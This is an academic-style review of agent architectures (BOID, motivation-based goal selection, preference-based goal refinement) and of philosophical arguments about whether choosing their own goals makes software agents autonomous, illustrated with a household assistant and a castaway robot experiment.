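In the conference example, swapping two numbers switches the agent from one hotel to another. The designer supplied the numbers, and the rest of the procedure works out what follows from them. One could object that the designer has therefore already resolved the conflict and the agent only looks up the answer. Governatori and colleagues describe BOID similarly, saying that beliefs always defeat conflicting intentions and that the relations among the other attitudes merely define which kinds of agent are admissible.

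Dastani and van der Torre describe two people who each have an obligation to pay a debt, an intention to attend a conference and a desire to go on holiday, but can afford only one of the three. The first treats obligations and intentions alike and puts both above desires. The second puts desires first, then intentions, then obligations. When each has to choose between visiting his mother and going to the cinema, the first visits his mother and the second goes to the cinema. Dastani and van der Torre argue that in many applications a designer cannot specify what an agent should do in each situation, because the situations are not known in advance. The designer can still use an agent type to specify a general pattern of behaviour.

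This answers the objection that the agent only looks up a decision. A designer who makes an agent social does not need to know that it will go to Washington. But the agent still does not choose whether to be social. The answer also becomes weaker as the designer adds exceptions. There are only six realistic types, but ten rules with separate priorities can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. A designer choosing among those orderings is much closer to deciding case by case.

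Beliefs should take priority over desires because an agent that reverses them will pursue things it believes it cannot have. Intentions should usually take priority over desires because an agent that reconsiders too readily wastes effort, as Bratman and colleagues argued. There is no similarly general argument for ranking obligations above or below desires, because the right order depends on what the obligations are and whom the agent is supposed to serve.

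A designer can also let others set some of the priorities or leave them unset. In the soft-constraint model, the user supplies advice and can weight goals. Broersen and colleagues allow partial orders in which neither desires nor obligations generally come first. In *Preferences and Assumption-Based Argumentation for Conflict-Free Normative Agents*, Gaertner and Toni resolve conflicts by comparing arguments, and their agents can order norms, beliefs, desires and intentions totally or partially. With a partial order, the designer has fewer priorities to set, but more conflicts may remain unresolved. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) extend the architecture to make the reasoning behind prioritising goals explicit. Priorities can also change with urgency, but then the agent needs a rule for changing them.

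Thomason also points out that a realistic case may involve too many desires for anyone to enter by hand, and that default logic cannot infer new rules from old ones. He suggests that a stronger logic might infer some desires, but he isn't sure how, or even whether, people infer desires, since they seem to feel many of them rather than reason their way to them.

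## How does the situation decide which preference becomes a goal now?

An agent whose priorities never change makes the same choice whenever the same options come up, even after one of them has stopped being useful. This can happen with a popular approach that gives each preferred state a fixed utility and adopts the state with the highest one as the goal. Suppose the household assistant gives a film 0.7 and a clean floor 0.5. It will choose the film tonight, tomorrow, and again right after the film ends. Rafique and colleagues object that the usefulness of a preferred state varies with the situation, which a static number can't reflect. They propose adjusting the number using the agent's motivations.

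The objection applies to agents that store one number per preferred state, but not to utility in decision theory, which is assigned to complete outcomes. An evening with a third film is a different outcome from an evening with a first one, so it can have a lower utility without any change in the preference ordering. But a designer would then have to specify a utility for every combination of recent films, dirty rooms and whatever else matters. Motivations let the agent calculate these utilities from a few numbers when it needs them.

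### From greed to a bank robbery

*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) uses greed to explain the difference between a motivation and a goal. Greed is a motivation because it doesn't specify a state of affairs to achieve, so an agent can't finish being greedy. If the agent's other motivations permit, greed may give it a reason to adopt a goal it can finish, such as robbing a bank. In someone with a strong fear of prison, the same greed might lead to a request for a pay rise instead.

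Each motivation in their model has a strength, which may be constant or vary with the agent's condition and surroundings. Hunger, for example, grows while the agent goes without food and shrinks when it eats. They use this to explain why the same stimulus doesn't always produce the same response. If the agent starts ignoring food that hasn't changed, something inside the agent must have changed.

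Luck and d'Inverno also distinguish behaviour that reduces a motivation, such as eating, from behaviour that only makes this possible, such as walking to the food. Since walking does not reduce hunger, an agent that judged each action by its immediate effect on hunger would have no reason to set off. This is one reason to use motivations to select goals and leave the individual steps to a planner.

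The simplest ways to choose are to act on any motivation whose strength exceeds a threshold, or to act on the strongest one. An agent with a threshold can stay idle when all its motivations are weak, whereas one that always follows the strongest will act even when little needs doing.

Luck and d'Inverno's own rule is more general. The agent keeps a store of known goals and adopts the set that would have the greatest effect on its motivations, given the goals it already has. It discards goals by a similar rule. Comparing sets makes sense because goals affect each other's value. For example, two films may each be worth watching tonight, but watching the second adds little once you've watched the first. However, a store of twenty goals has more than a million subsets, and Luck and d'Inverno define the best one without giving a procedure for finding it. They also leave open how to calculate a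 motivational effect, so that designers can fit different mechanisms into the model.

All the goals come from the store, so a greedy agent will rob a bank only if that goal is already stored. Luck and d'Inverno nevertheless call an agent autonomous if it generates goals from its own motivations.

### What a goal is worth

Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno (2003), in *Towards a Motivation-Based Approach for Evaluating Goals*, describe how the situation changes a motivation. Every motivation has an intensity from 0 to 1 and a set of cues, which are features of the environment that the agent watches for. Some cues change the intensity by a fixed amount, as when a particular person comes into view. Others change it in proportion to a measurement, such as the number of books lying around a room. For a cue with a fixed effect $e$, the new intensity is

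$$i' = \min(i_{\max},\ i + e)$$

where $i$ is the old intensity and $i_{\max}$ is the highest that the designer allows for that motivation.

The agent then calculates a goal's worth, also from 0 to 1, from the motivation behind it, the goal itself and the current environment. Eating, for example, is worth much more to a hungry agent than to one that has just eaten. A second function, "mitigation", determines how far a given state relieves the motivation. A state that fully matches the goal relieves it most, but one that comes close, such as having eaten half a meal, still relieves it partly. Haddawy and Hanks's planners also gave credit for partial success, but with weights that a designer had fixed beforehand. Munroe and colleagues specify the inputs and outputs of both functions but give no formula for either, so two designers could follow the model faithfully and build agents that make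 different choices.

*Towards Motivation-Based Decisions for Worth Goals*, a longer paper by Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno, gives a numerical example. An agent manages a stock of electronic parts and is short of ten transistors and five batteries. A transistor costs \$20 and takes one hour to process, and a battery costs \$10 and takes two hours. (The paper's prose and equations disagree on some of these figures, and those here follow the equations.) The full order would cost \$250 and take 20 hours, but the agent has only \$100 and 10 hours.

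Three motivations affect the decision. Saving time has an intensity of 0.5, restocking about 0.3 and economy 0.2. The agent satisfies them in order of intensity, without undoing what it has achieved for an earlier one. Munroe and colleagues report that it buys three transistors and three batteries, which cost \$90 and take nine hours.

But the ranking doesn't support buying three transistors and three batteries. Restocking ranks above economy, so the agent should get as close as it can to a full stock within ten hours and only then consider the money. If every missing part counts equally, it should buy ten transistors and no batteries, which would take exactly ten hours, cost \$200, and leave it five parts short instead of nine. Buying three of each makes sense only if the budget is as strict as the time limit. In that case the order of the three intensities makes no difference, and the agent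 could have decided using the two limits, without any motivations.

### Satisfaction and contribution

Rafique and Huang describe a motivation by its satisfaction level rather than its intensity, on a scale from 0 (fully dissatisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied). Each preferred state raises this level by its contribution value. For example, the clean floor adds 0.5 to cleanliness, and the film adds 0.7 to entertainment.

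The floor's entry is reactive, so it counts only while the floor is clean. The film's entry is proactive and counts again with each viewing. Meeting a friend, another of Rafique and Huang's examples, works the same way. The agent can choose a proactive preference without anything having gone wrong, but another film will be worth choosing next week only if the agent's level of entertainment has fallen in the meantime, as satiety does after a meal.

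Rafique and Huang leave the rule for selecting goals outside the scope of their paper. The following rule is only an illustration, and is not theirs. For each preferred state that does not already hold, the assistant calculates

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{satisfaction}) \times \text{contribution}$$

and adopts the state with the highest score. The first factor measures how much the motivation still lacks, and the second how much the preferred state would do for it. Suppose the floor is dirty on both of these evenings:

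| | Cleanliness | Entertainment | Score of clean floor | Score of film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evening | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Second evening | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |

On the first evening the home is mostly clean and the residents are bored, so the assistant selects the film. On the second evening it selects the floor. An assistant that used the contributions as fixed utilities would select the film both times, because the film contributes 0.7 and the floor only 0.5. The first evening could lead to the second. If contributions add to satisfaction, the film raises entertainment from 0.2 to 0.9, while cleanliness may drop to 0.4 because someone has been cooking.

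Comparing scores across motivations implicitly gives cleanliness and entertainment equal weight. This matters little here, because cleanliness would have to count more than eleven times as much as entertainment for the floor to be chosen on the first evening, and entertainment more than four times as much as cleanliness for the film to be chosen on the second. When the scores are closer, the weights could change the choice, so someone has to set them.

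*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) gives a household agent a "persona", a fixed list of weights for seven values such as achievement and stimulation. The values are adapted to home life from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The agent looks for the course of action with the greatest total gain in value. Its weights stay the same in every situation, so if it chooses differently on different evenings, the available gains must have changed.

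The choice of formula can also change which goal is selected. Multiplying the contribution by the shortfall is convenient, but one could also argue that a film can't add more entertainment than is lacking, and score each option by the smaller of the two numbers. Both formulas give the same choices on the two evenings in the table. But with cleanliness at 0.4 and entertainment at 0.55, multiplying selects the film (0.315 to 0.30), while taking the smaller number selects the floor (0.5 to 0.45). The idea that goals serve motivations doesn't determine which formula is right, so a designer would have to test them against what the residents want.

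Scores that follow the situation can also make an agent switch goals too often. Suppose cleanliness is at 0.4 and entertainment at 0.6. The floor scores 0.30 and the film 0.28, so the assistant starts mopping. Ten minutes later, entertainment has drifted down to 0.55 and the film scores 0.315. An assistant that always followed the highest score would leave the floor half mopped, which is the problem persistence was supposed to solve. If the assistant switched only for a lead of, say, 0.1, it would finish the floor in this case.

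Another weakness is that the rule depends only on the present situation. If guests are coming tomorrow at nine and the assistant will have no time to clean in the morning, it should clean tonight, however bored the residents are. Liu (2014) describes agents that plan continually to maximize their total long-term reward. They pursue a goal only for what they expect it to add to that total. Such an agent would take the guests into account if it could predict their visit and had time to work out the consequences. The illustrative rule, by contrast, needs only two subtractions and two multiplications.

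### Goals for later

An agent can also adopt a goal now and attend to it later. Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, points out that the event that gives rise to a goal often comes long before the right time to act on it. If a resident asks at noon for a dry carpet by eight, the assistant has a goal at noon but may have no reason to do anything until seven. Other goals recur, like eating several times a day or attending lectures according to a timetable. Norman's agents generate recurring goals automatically, so they don't have to reason their way to the same goal each time.

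Agents like this can accumulate any number of goals, and thinking about each one uses some of their reasoning capacity. Finding the best combination of goals to attend to is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of goals grows. Norman warns of "cognitive overload", in which an agent spends so much effort keeping track of its goals that it can't reach any meaningful decision.

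Norman's solution is to attach an alarm to each waiting goal. The agent's planner ignores the goal until the alarm goes off. Deadlines, opportunities, dangers and the time the agent has already committed all affect when this happens. For instance, if the carpet dryer happens to be free at three, the assistant may do well to consider the carpet then, because that would save planning and perhaps work. The alarm must also get past a threshold that rises as the agent gets busier, which he measures roughly by the time it has committed to action and the importance of the goals behind those actions.

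In the illustration, the assistant scored every preferred state on its list each time it chose. With alarms, it scores only the few worth considering now, and can go for days without thinking about some of the rest. But the filter has to be crude to be fast, so it will sometimes hold back a goal that deserved attention. Bratman and colleagues accepted the same risk when they let an agent's existing plans screen out new options.

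*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes a design that combines a fast process, in which the most urgent need dominates, with a slower one that weighs several goals together. Both contribute to the decision, in proportions that change continuously with urgency and the agent's level of arousal.

### A test with a castaway robot

Few of these designs come with experiments that compare an agent with motivations to one without. Addison (2024) attempts such a comparison in *la VIDA* with a simulated household robot called Alfred, which loses its family during a sea voyage and ends up on a desert island. Alfred is still fully functional, but its assigned goals, such as vacuuming floors, no longer apply, so it has to choose new ones.

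Alfred's motivation system includes its roles, a personality profile, Schwartz's ten values, and needs for autonomy, power, affiliation and achievement. Alfred values achievement at 1, the maximum, and pleasure at −1, the minimum. The system ranks possible goals by how useful they are and how well they fit this profile. The choice also depends on the situation. Alfred first discards goals whose preconditions don't hold, such as cooking when there is no food. Each goal also has an urgency that grows until Alfred selects the goal, then returns to zero. Alfred also records how its attempts at each goal went and uses these records in later choices.

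Addison ran what she calls an ablation test, which normally means removing one component of a system and keeping everything else the same. The version without motivations worked in the family home and chose among three assigned goals. The version with motivations was on the island and chose among six, which included the same three. Each goal had a fixed utility:

| Goal | Utility | At home, without motivations | On the island, with motivations |
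|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 17 | No | Yes |
| Farm | 16 | No | Yes |
| Maintain self | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Clean area | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explore | 6 | No | Yes |
| Replenish energy | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Addison ran each version 100 times, with up to seven goals in a run, and averaged the utility it had accumulated after each goal. The version with motivations did better overall. She calls the results encouraging but "far from conclusive". The journal version, *La VIDA* (Addison, 2025), also concludes that motivations seem to lead the agent to more useful goals.

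The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the two versions differed in more than their motivations. The two most useful goals, cooking and farming, were available only on the island. The six island goals have an average utility of 11 and the three home goals an average of 9, so even a robot that always succeeded at randomly chosen goals would have done better on the island. Over seven goals, the highest possible total utility was 91 at home and 119 on the island. Alfred also started with different battery levels in the two places, and each place had different objects to clean or use.

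The measure of success is also a problem because it gives each goal a fixed score. Cleaning an area is worth 10 both on the island and at home, whether the place is filthy or Alfred cleaned it five minutes ago. Rafique and colleagues objected to such static utilities. If usefulness varies with the situation, a fixed score can't show whether Alfred chose the right moment for a goal. On this measure, a robot that picked the most useful goal it could achieve would be hard to beat, with or without a personality.

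The experiment does show that the system runs and that Alfred can keep selecting and completing goals after its original ones became pointless. A test of whether motivations help Alfred choose well would put both versions on the same island with the same six goals, and score them on something that depends on the circumstances, such as whether Alfred ate when food was short. Addison generated the values for each goal randomly once and then kept them, and she suggests repeating the experiment with many random sets. This would show whether the result depends on one lucky set, but it would not remove the advantage of the longer list.

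### Filling in an abstract goal

Even a good score for a motivation may leave the goal vague. Films that contribute 0.7 each to entertainment always have the same score. The assistant can use its motivations to select "a film watched" as its goal, but it needs something else to decide which film.

Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, call a goal with such gaps, such as eating something, meeting someone or selling something to somebody, an abstract goal. Many BDI agents can adopt abstract goals, but by default they fill each gap with the first option listed in their program. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues instead use preferences to fill the gaps. As in Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal, these preferences are comparisons with other things equal, and most hold only under some condition.

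Their example is an agent that receives the goal of going to a restaurant and ordering a meal. It knows a French and an Italian restaurant, two soups, two main courses and two wines, so there are eight possible meals. Its preferences include these:

- In a French restaurant it prefers fish to meat, and in an Italian one meat to fish.
- With fish as the main course it prefers vegetable soup, and with meat it prefers fish soup.
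- With vegetable soup it prefers red wine, and with fish soup white.
- If it is already in a restaurant, it prefers to stay there, whatever the meal.
- Otherwise, it prefers an Italian restaurant with a meat dish to any other combination of restaurant and main course.

Suppose the agent is in the French restaurant and its goal specifies nothing about the meal. It stays there and chooses fish, which leads it to choose vegetable soup and then red wine. By default, it would have walked to the Italian restaurant and ordered vegetable soup, fish and white wine, only because those options came first. Now suppose the agent is at home and its goal specifies meat. It goes to the Italian restaurant and orders fish soup and white wine with the meat. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, so the different choices come from its location and instructions.

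The agent looks for an option that is "undominated", meaning that no active preference ranks another option above it. With $n$ preferences and $m$ options, this takes on the order of $nm^2$ checks, or at most 384 for eight meals and the six rules about food. If the preferences are circular, every option may lose to some other, and the agent then chooses the first in the list.

Because the agent fills the gaps one step at a time, it chooses the restaurant before it compares the meals there. This can go wrong in the same way as choosing goals before plans. The agent prefers to stay put whatever the meal, so it would stay in a French restaurant with a poor kitchen even if the best meal in town were next door.

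In this method, preferences determine the form of a goal but not whether the agent adopts it. The agent already has the goal of ordering a meal when it applies its preferences, and it would order even if it had just eaten. Motivations could determine whether the agent adopts the goal. If its hunger were weak, the goal would get a low score and the agent would not adopt it.

Conditional preferences also need no numbers, so they are easier to write down than contribution values, and a reader can easily see why the agent ordered red wine. But each rule covers only the conditions its designer thought of. With contribution values, if friends arrive unexpectedly, the agent's motivation for company grows, which raises the score of every preferred state that serves it, such as a shared meal or a board game. A designer using only rules would have to mention visitors in the rule for each of these states.

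## Does selecting its own goals make an agent more autonomous?

The assistant that picks a film one evening and a clean floor the next does so without anyone telling it which to choose. Many people would call that autonomy. Rafique and Huang argue that it adds none, and their argument has four steps:

1. An agent's goals are preferences that it has selected.
2. A programmer supplied those preferences.
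3. The agent therefore cannot identify any goal beyond what the programmer supplied.
4. Selecting goals therefore does not increase the agent's overall autonomy.

They grant that the agent has more goals after selecting than before. But they think it has learned nothing new about what to pursue, because all of those goals were already on its list.

In their full paper, in the proceedings edited by Dix and Witteveen, Rafique and Huang use the example of a computerised home to explain why this matters. The home's assistant suggests activities to the residents, such as having the fan repaired or going for a walk. A programmer can prepare it for situations that are easy to foresee, but too many others arise in a home to prepare for them all. They conclude that an agent confined to its original list is of limited use and needs a way to form new preferences.

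### Do an agent's goals stay within its program?

Step 1 is true by definition in Rafique and Huang's framework, if subgoals like a trip to the charger count as parts of plans. Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because they count obligations as preferences. If a resident asks at noon for a dry carpet by eight and the assistant accepts, the obligation came from the resident, while the programmer supplied only a rule for accepting requests and could not have known about this one.

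The assistant then has a goal that its programmer never listed, so step 3 fails for it. But nobody would call it more autonomous for doing whatever the residents ask. An agent can go beyond its program without being autonomous, so refuting step 3 would not refute step 4.

Step 3 also depends on how the programmer writes the preferences. Rafique and Huang's entries are about particular objects, so if the residents build a conservatory, an assistant with entries for only the kitchen floor and the hall floor has no preference about the new floor. If its entry instead covers every floor in the home, the assistant will adopt the goal of cleaning the conservatory floor as soon as it recognises that this is a floor. The programmer supplied the general preference but never thought of this goal. Rafique and Huang could reply that the general entry widens the limit on the assistant's goals without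 removing it, since the entry still doesn't cover table tops.

A goal can come to require something new even if its entry in the agent's program stays the same. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an agent understands its goal in terms of what it knows about the world, so the goal's meaning may change as the agent learns. He uses Petersen's example of an extremely capable machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If the machine uses up all the paper and all the people, does a clip-shaped object that nobody can use still count as a paper clip? Similarly, an assistant programmed to keep a floor clean may learn about bacteria and no longer count the floor as clean just because it looks clean.

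Step 3 is therefore roughly true of the agents that Rafique and Huang describe, whose entries are specific and whose concepts don't change, but not of every agent with programmed preferences. The problem with step 4 is that it doesn't specify what the agent is supposed to be autonomous from.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation. As Castelfranchi (2011) puts it in a later talk, an agent is autonomous from one thing but perhaps not from another. Three meanings matter for Rafique and Huang's argument:

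- **Independence from the designer:** what the agent pursues does not merely follow from what its designer wanted it to pursue.
- **Independence from other agents:** users, colleagues and other programs cannot simply set the agent's goals.
- **Unaided range:** the agent can handle many situations without anyone's help.

An agent can have one of these kinds of autonomy without the others. A toddler has a strong will and no designer, but can do little without help. An automatic car wash can do its whole job on its own, although its designer decided everything about that job.

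To see what goal generation changes, compare three household assistants with the same list of preferred states:

| Assistant | Does a resident have to choose its goals? | Can it respond when the residents are bored? | Who supplied its preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for instructions | Yes | Only if someone tells it to | The designer |
| Follows a timetable | No | No | The designer |
| Selects by motivation | No | Yes | The designer |

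The assistant that selects by motivation is more independent of the residents than the one that waits, and it has a greater unaided range than either of the others, but it is no more independent of its designer. Rafique and Huang's conclusion is therefore right if autonomy means independence from the designer, but wrong if it means independence from the residents or unaided range.

### Independence from other agents

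In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995), autonomy depends on where an agent's goals come from. The paper distinguishes objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object is anything that has attributes and can perform actions. An agent is an object that serves a goal, which need not be its own. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates goals.

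By this definition even a cup can be an agent. On a shelf it is only an object, but when someone fills it with coffee, it serves that person's goal of storing coffee. In Luck and d'Inverno's account, the cup satisfies a goal without having one. They imagine a half-full cup of lemon tea on a café table. The waiter leaves the cup if he thinks it is still storing a customer's tea, and clears it away if he thinks it serves no purpose.

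Luck and d'Inverno's robot can be an object, an agent or an autonomous agent. Without a goal, it can move its arms only at random, so it is an object. With the goal of riveting a panel, it is an agent. With motivations such as achievement, hunger and self-preservation, it becomes autonomous. Achievement leads it to fit tyres to cars, hunger leads it to recharge when its power is low, and self-preservation leads it to pause before it overheats. Luck and d'Inverno call it autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

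The version in the 1998 paper by Luck and d'Inverno adds a bottom level, the entity, which needs only attributes. The rest of the hierarchy is then a matter of which sets are empty:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Object} &= \text{Entity with } \textit{capabilities} \neq \varnothing \\
\text{Agent} &= \text{Object with } \textit{goals} \neq \varnothing \\
\text{Autonomous agent} &= \text{Agent with } \textit{motivations} \neq \varnothing
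\end{aligned}
$$

The hierarchy needs autonomous agents at its top level to explain where goals begin. A cup, for example, gets its goal from the person drinking the tea. If that person had also got the goal from someone else, and so on, the chain would never end. An autonomous agent ends it by generating the goal itself.

The class also determines how others can use a thing. Anyone can pour tea into an unused cup. If an office-mate is using the cup as a paperweight, one can negotiate with her or take the cup and risk a quarrel. An autonomous agent helps others only when its own motivations favour helping. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe give the example of Michael, who needs help with a paper and asks Steve, who may refuse.

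Castelfranchi makes a similar point by distinguishing executive from motivational autonomy. An assistant with executive autonomy decides how to do what a resident has asked. An assistant with motivational autonomy, or goal autonomy, also decides whether to do it, and adopts another's goal only for its own reasons. Suppose a visitor asks the assistant to stop mopping and play music. The assistant learns that the visitor wants music, but it adopts playing music as a goal only if this would serve something it already prefers, such as a pleasant evening for the residents.

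The visitor can still influence the assistant by changing what it believes. If the visitor says that the residents love this song and the assistant believes it, the assistant may have its own reason to play it. Promises and threats don't work on beliefs in the same way, because offering a reward for playing the song doesn't make it true that the residents like it. An agent that checks both its beliefs and the goals it adopts is therefore harder to control than one that checks only its goals.

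Goal generation makes this kind of independence possible, because an agent without preferences of its own has nothing to test a request against. But it doesn't guarantee independence, since a designer can give every request the highest priority, and the agent will then go through its selection procedure and still obey.

Luck and colleagues describe a proposal by Barber and Martin that measures an agent's autonomy by its share in a decision. Under this proposal, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that decides jointly has less as more agents take part, and one that only carries out commands has none. An assistant that lets a plumber decide what to do about a leak has therefore given up autonomy. Luck and colleagues instead treat autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks. In their view, the assistant keeps its autonomy if it deferred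 to the plumber for its own reasons.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, hold that acting within a group or organisation limits an agent's autonomy, but may also give it powers and resources that increase its autonomy. For example, an assistant that shares a carpet dryer with the flat next door must negotiate over when to use it, but without the neighbours it couldn't dry carpets at all.

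More independence isn't always desirable. Luck and colleagues think their strong form of autonomy could be very dangerous in agents that control tanks or missiles. Castelfranchi argues that dependence and power relations should limit an agent's autonomy. For example, a resident who asks the assistant to stop because the floor is slippery wants it to stop without considering whether stopping serves its motivations.

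### Handling situations unaided

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, measures an agent's autonomy by how rich a set of goals it can pursue. A car that only keeps to its lane has little autonomy, and it would have far more if it could also overtake, cross intersections and deal with complex traffic.

This seems to contradict Rafique and Huang directly, since engineers may have specified every manoeuvre. But Sifakis is concerned with systems that provide services with little or no human intervention. He measures the range of what they can do unaided, and for that purpose it makes no difference who specified the goals.

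The range of situations an agent can handle without help depends only partly on its set of goals. Two cars might perform the same ten manoeuvres, and so be able to pursue the same goals, but one decides for itself when to overtake while the other waits for the driver to decide. The second car works only with an attentive driver. An agent's preferences limit the situations it can handle, and goal generation determines how many of those it can handle without help. Adding goals without a good way to choose among them could even make an agent less reliable.

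Sifakis's own design includes such a selection process. The agent monitors conditions it needs to keep working, such as a sufficiently charged battery. When one fails, the agent forms a "meta-goal", a set of goals that could each restore the condition. For a low battery, these might be to recharge at station A, recharge at station B or replace the battery. The agent removes the goals that are infeasible or forbidden by its norms, and selects the most useful of the rest.

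The conditions can also be social. In one of his examples, a factory delivery robot with a faulty sensor leaves several packages in the wrong places, so the other machines and the human supervisors stop trusting it. The robot could ask for a diagnostic check, offer test deliveries, or ask a person to verify its future ones. It compares these options by time, energy and the urgency of the deliveries still waiting. An engineer may have programmed all three responses, but nobody has to notice the loss of trust and tell the robot to respond.

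Pandžić and colleagues consider anticipation a hallmark of autonomous agency, and their BOID\* architecture adds it to BOID. They object that rules in the original BOID start from what the agent observes, so the agent only reacts. In BOID\*, rules for desires and obligations start from a purpose and work back to what the agent would have to do. This is a form of abduction, reasoning from a result to something that would produce it. For example, a person who wants dinner reasons that this requires buying pasta, which requires going to the supermarket, and so forms the intention to go there.

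The same method changes how the agent handles conflicts. In an example adapted from the philosopher John Horty, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. In the original BOID, the designer would write one rule for keeping the appointment and another for helping the child, and give the second a higher priority. The agent would help the child, but its rules would not include the reason why helping takes priority.

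A BOID\* agent builds two chains of reasoning. One starts from the purpose of saving life and leads to helping a drowning child. The other starts from the purpose of keeping promises and leads to meeting a friend. The designer ranks saving life above keeping promises. If a child is drowning, the agent therefore forms the intention to help and reduces the priority of its earlier intention to meet the friend to zero.

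BOID\* also handles the decaf problem, in which an agent concluded that decaf was available because it wanted some. A BOID\* agent reasons that it can have decaf only if there is some, and forms the conditional intention to have decaf if it is available, without concluding whether it is. This is better than self-deception, and the agent is ready to act if it finds out that there is decaf.

Ranking purposes instead of actions can save the designer a lot of work. Suppose an agent might have promised to keep any of ten kinds of appointment, and could save a life in any of ten kinds of emergency. Ranking the actions directly would take 100 comparisons, whereas ranking the two purposes, keeping promises and saving lives, takes one. The agent can then deal with a combination the designer never considered, as long as it recognises which purpose each action serves.

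Pandžić and colleagues expect a truly autonomous agent to rely on its own judgement of values, but their formalism does not include such a judgement. The agent's theory starts with a rule that it should save lives and a ranking that puts this rule above keeping promises, and neither is justified further. The agent only works out what follows from values that somebody else chose. They plan to replace such rankings with rules about when, for instance, obligations matter more than desires. This would make the agent more flexible, but the designer would still have to supply those rules unless the agent could form them itself.

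### Independence from the designer

As with BOID's agent types, a designer can supply a selection rule without knowing what situations the agent will meet, so in one sense the designer did not choose tonight's film. This is the best reason to think that selecting goals makes an agent more independent of its designer, even when its preferences are fixed.

Suppose, though, that the assistant can distinguish ten kinds of evening and can adopt any combination of its three preferred states as goals. There are eight combinations, so there are $8^{10}$, or more than a billion, ways to assign one to each kind of evening. A selection rule is a short way to specify one of these assignments. The designer could have written the same assignment as a table, and the assistant would have behaved identically. Few people would think the table made the assistant independent of its designer.

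Responding to facts that the designer never knew does not make an agent independent of its designer, since even a thermostat does this when it responds to tonight's temperature. The assistant differs from a thermostat mainly in how many facts affect its choice and how much it has to work out from them. These differences are important. They let the assistant handle more situations without help, which relieves the designer of many decisions, but they don't give it any aim that the designer did not give it.

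Luck and d'Inverno's autonomous agents are in the same position. Their 1998 paper reports a distinction by Luc Steels between automatic systems and autonomous ones, which form and adapt their behaviour as they operate. On this view most robots are merely automatic, because they are not independent of their designers' control. Yet the agents in Luck and d'Inverno's own model have a fixed range of motivations, which they say one can regard as innate. The formal specification in the 1995 paper also restricts the agent's goals to those in its store:

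$$
\textit{goals} \subseteq \textit{goalbase} \quad\text{and}\quad \textit{goals}' \subseteq \textit{goalbase}
$$

Here $\textit{goals}$ are the agent's goals before it generates new ones, $\textit{goals}'$ are its goals afterwards, and $\textit{goalbase}$ is the store of known goals. The formula is nearly the same as step 3 of Rafique and Huang's argument. Luck and d'Inverno accept this limit but don't draw the conclusion in step 4.

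Most of the disagreement is therefore about what "autonomous" means. Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead to goals and affects the reasoning or behaviour meant to satisfy them. By that definition, Rafique and Huang's assistant already has motivations and is already autonomous. Luck and colleagues also acknowledge that designers can constrain and guide an autonomous agent by choosing its motivations. The designer still influences the agent, but from within, which makes that influence harder for others to interfere with.

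Totschnig defends a stricter standard. He observes that engineers usually call an agent autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, whereas philosophers mean that it decides its own goal or principle of action. He cites a 2004 paper in which Witkowski and Stathis require an autonomous agent to set its own agenda of goals but give it a preference ordering that ultimately determines which goals it chooses. Totschnig concludes that the agent chooses only subordinate goals, a complaint close to Rafique and Huang's.

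His standard also counts against Rafique and Huang's remedy, which is for an agent to learn new preferences by comparing unfamiliar objects with familiar ones. The agent would still have its programmed motivations, and it would derive the new preferences from the old ones by a programmed rule. If goals add no autonomy because the agent derives them from something programmed, preferences learned this way should add none either.

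A learned preference, unlike a selected goal, was not on the original list, as Rafique and Huang could point out, but this difference mainly widens the range of situations the agent can handle. In their own example, programmed preferences fall short because nobody can foresee everything that happens in a home. An engineer could also reduce that problem by sending the assistant fifty well-chosen new preferences in a software update, but the update would not make the assistant any more independent of its designers.

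### Endorsing preferences one did not choose

Step 4 would also be hard to accept when applied to people. People are born wanting food and company, and they get many of their other desires from their families and cultures. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* concludes that autonomy requires the capacity to assess one's desires critically. It cannot require people to create their desires from nothing, because then no one would be autonomous.

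The best-known account of this kind comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces the current debate to his work and Gerald Dworkin's in the 1970s. Both asked which of a person's decisions deserve protection from well-meaning interference. Frankfurt distinguishes a first-order desire, such as wanting a drink, from a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. Roughly, a person acts autonomously if they have a second-order volition in favor of the desire they act on, regardless of what caused the desire or the volition.

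Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Lecture notes from MIT point out that the wanton may still have conflicting desires, such as wanting the drug and wanting not to take it.

The household assistant resembles Frankfurt's wanton. It chooses the floor over the film by comparing two first-order preferences and acting on the one with the higher score. It has no preference about whether cleanliness should outweigh entertainment. Goal generation settles conflicts between desires, but so does whatever leads the wanton to take the drug. On Frankfurt's view, a better selection procedure would not make the assistant autonomous, though for a different reason than Rafique and Huang give.

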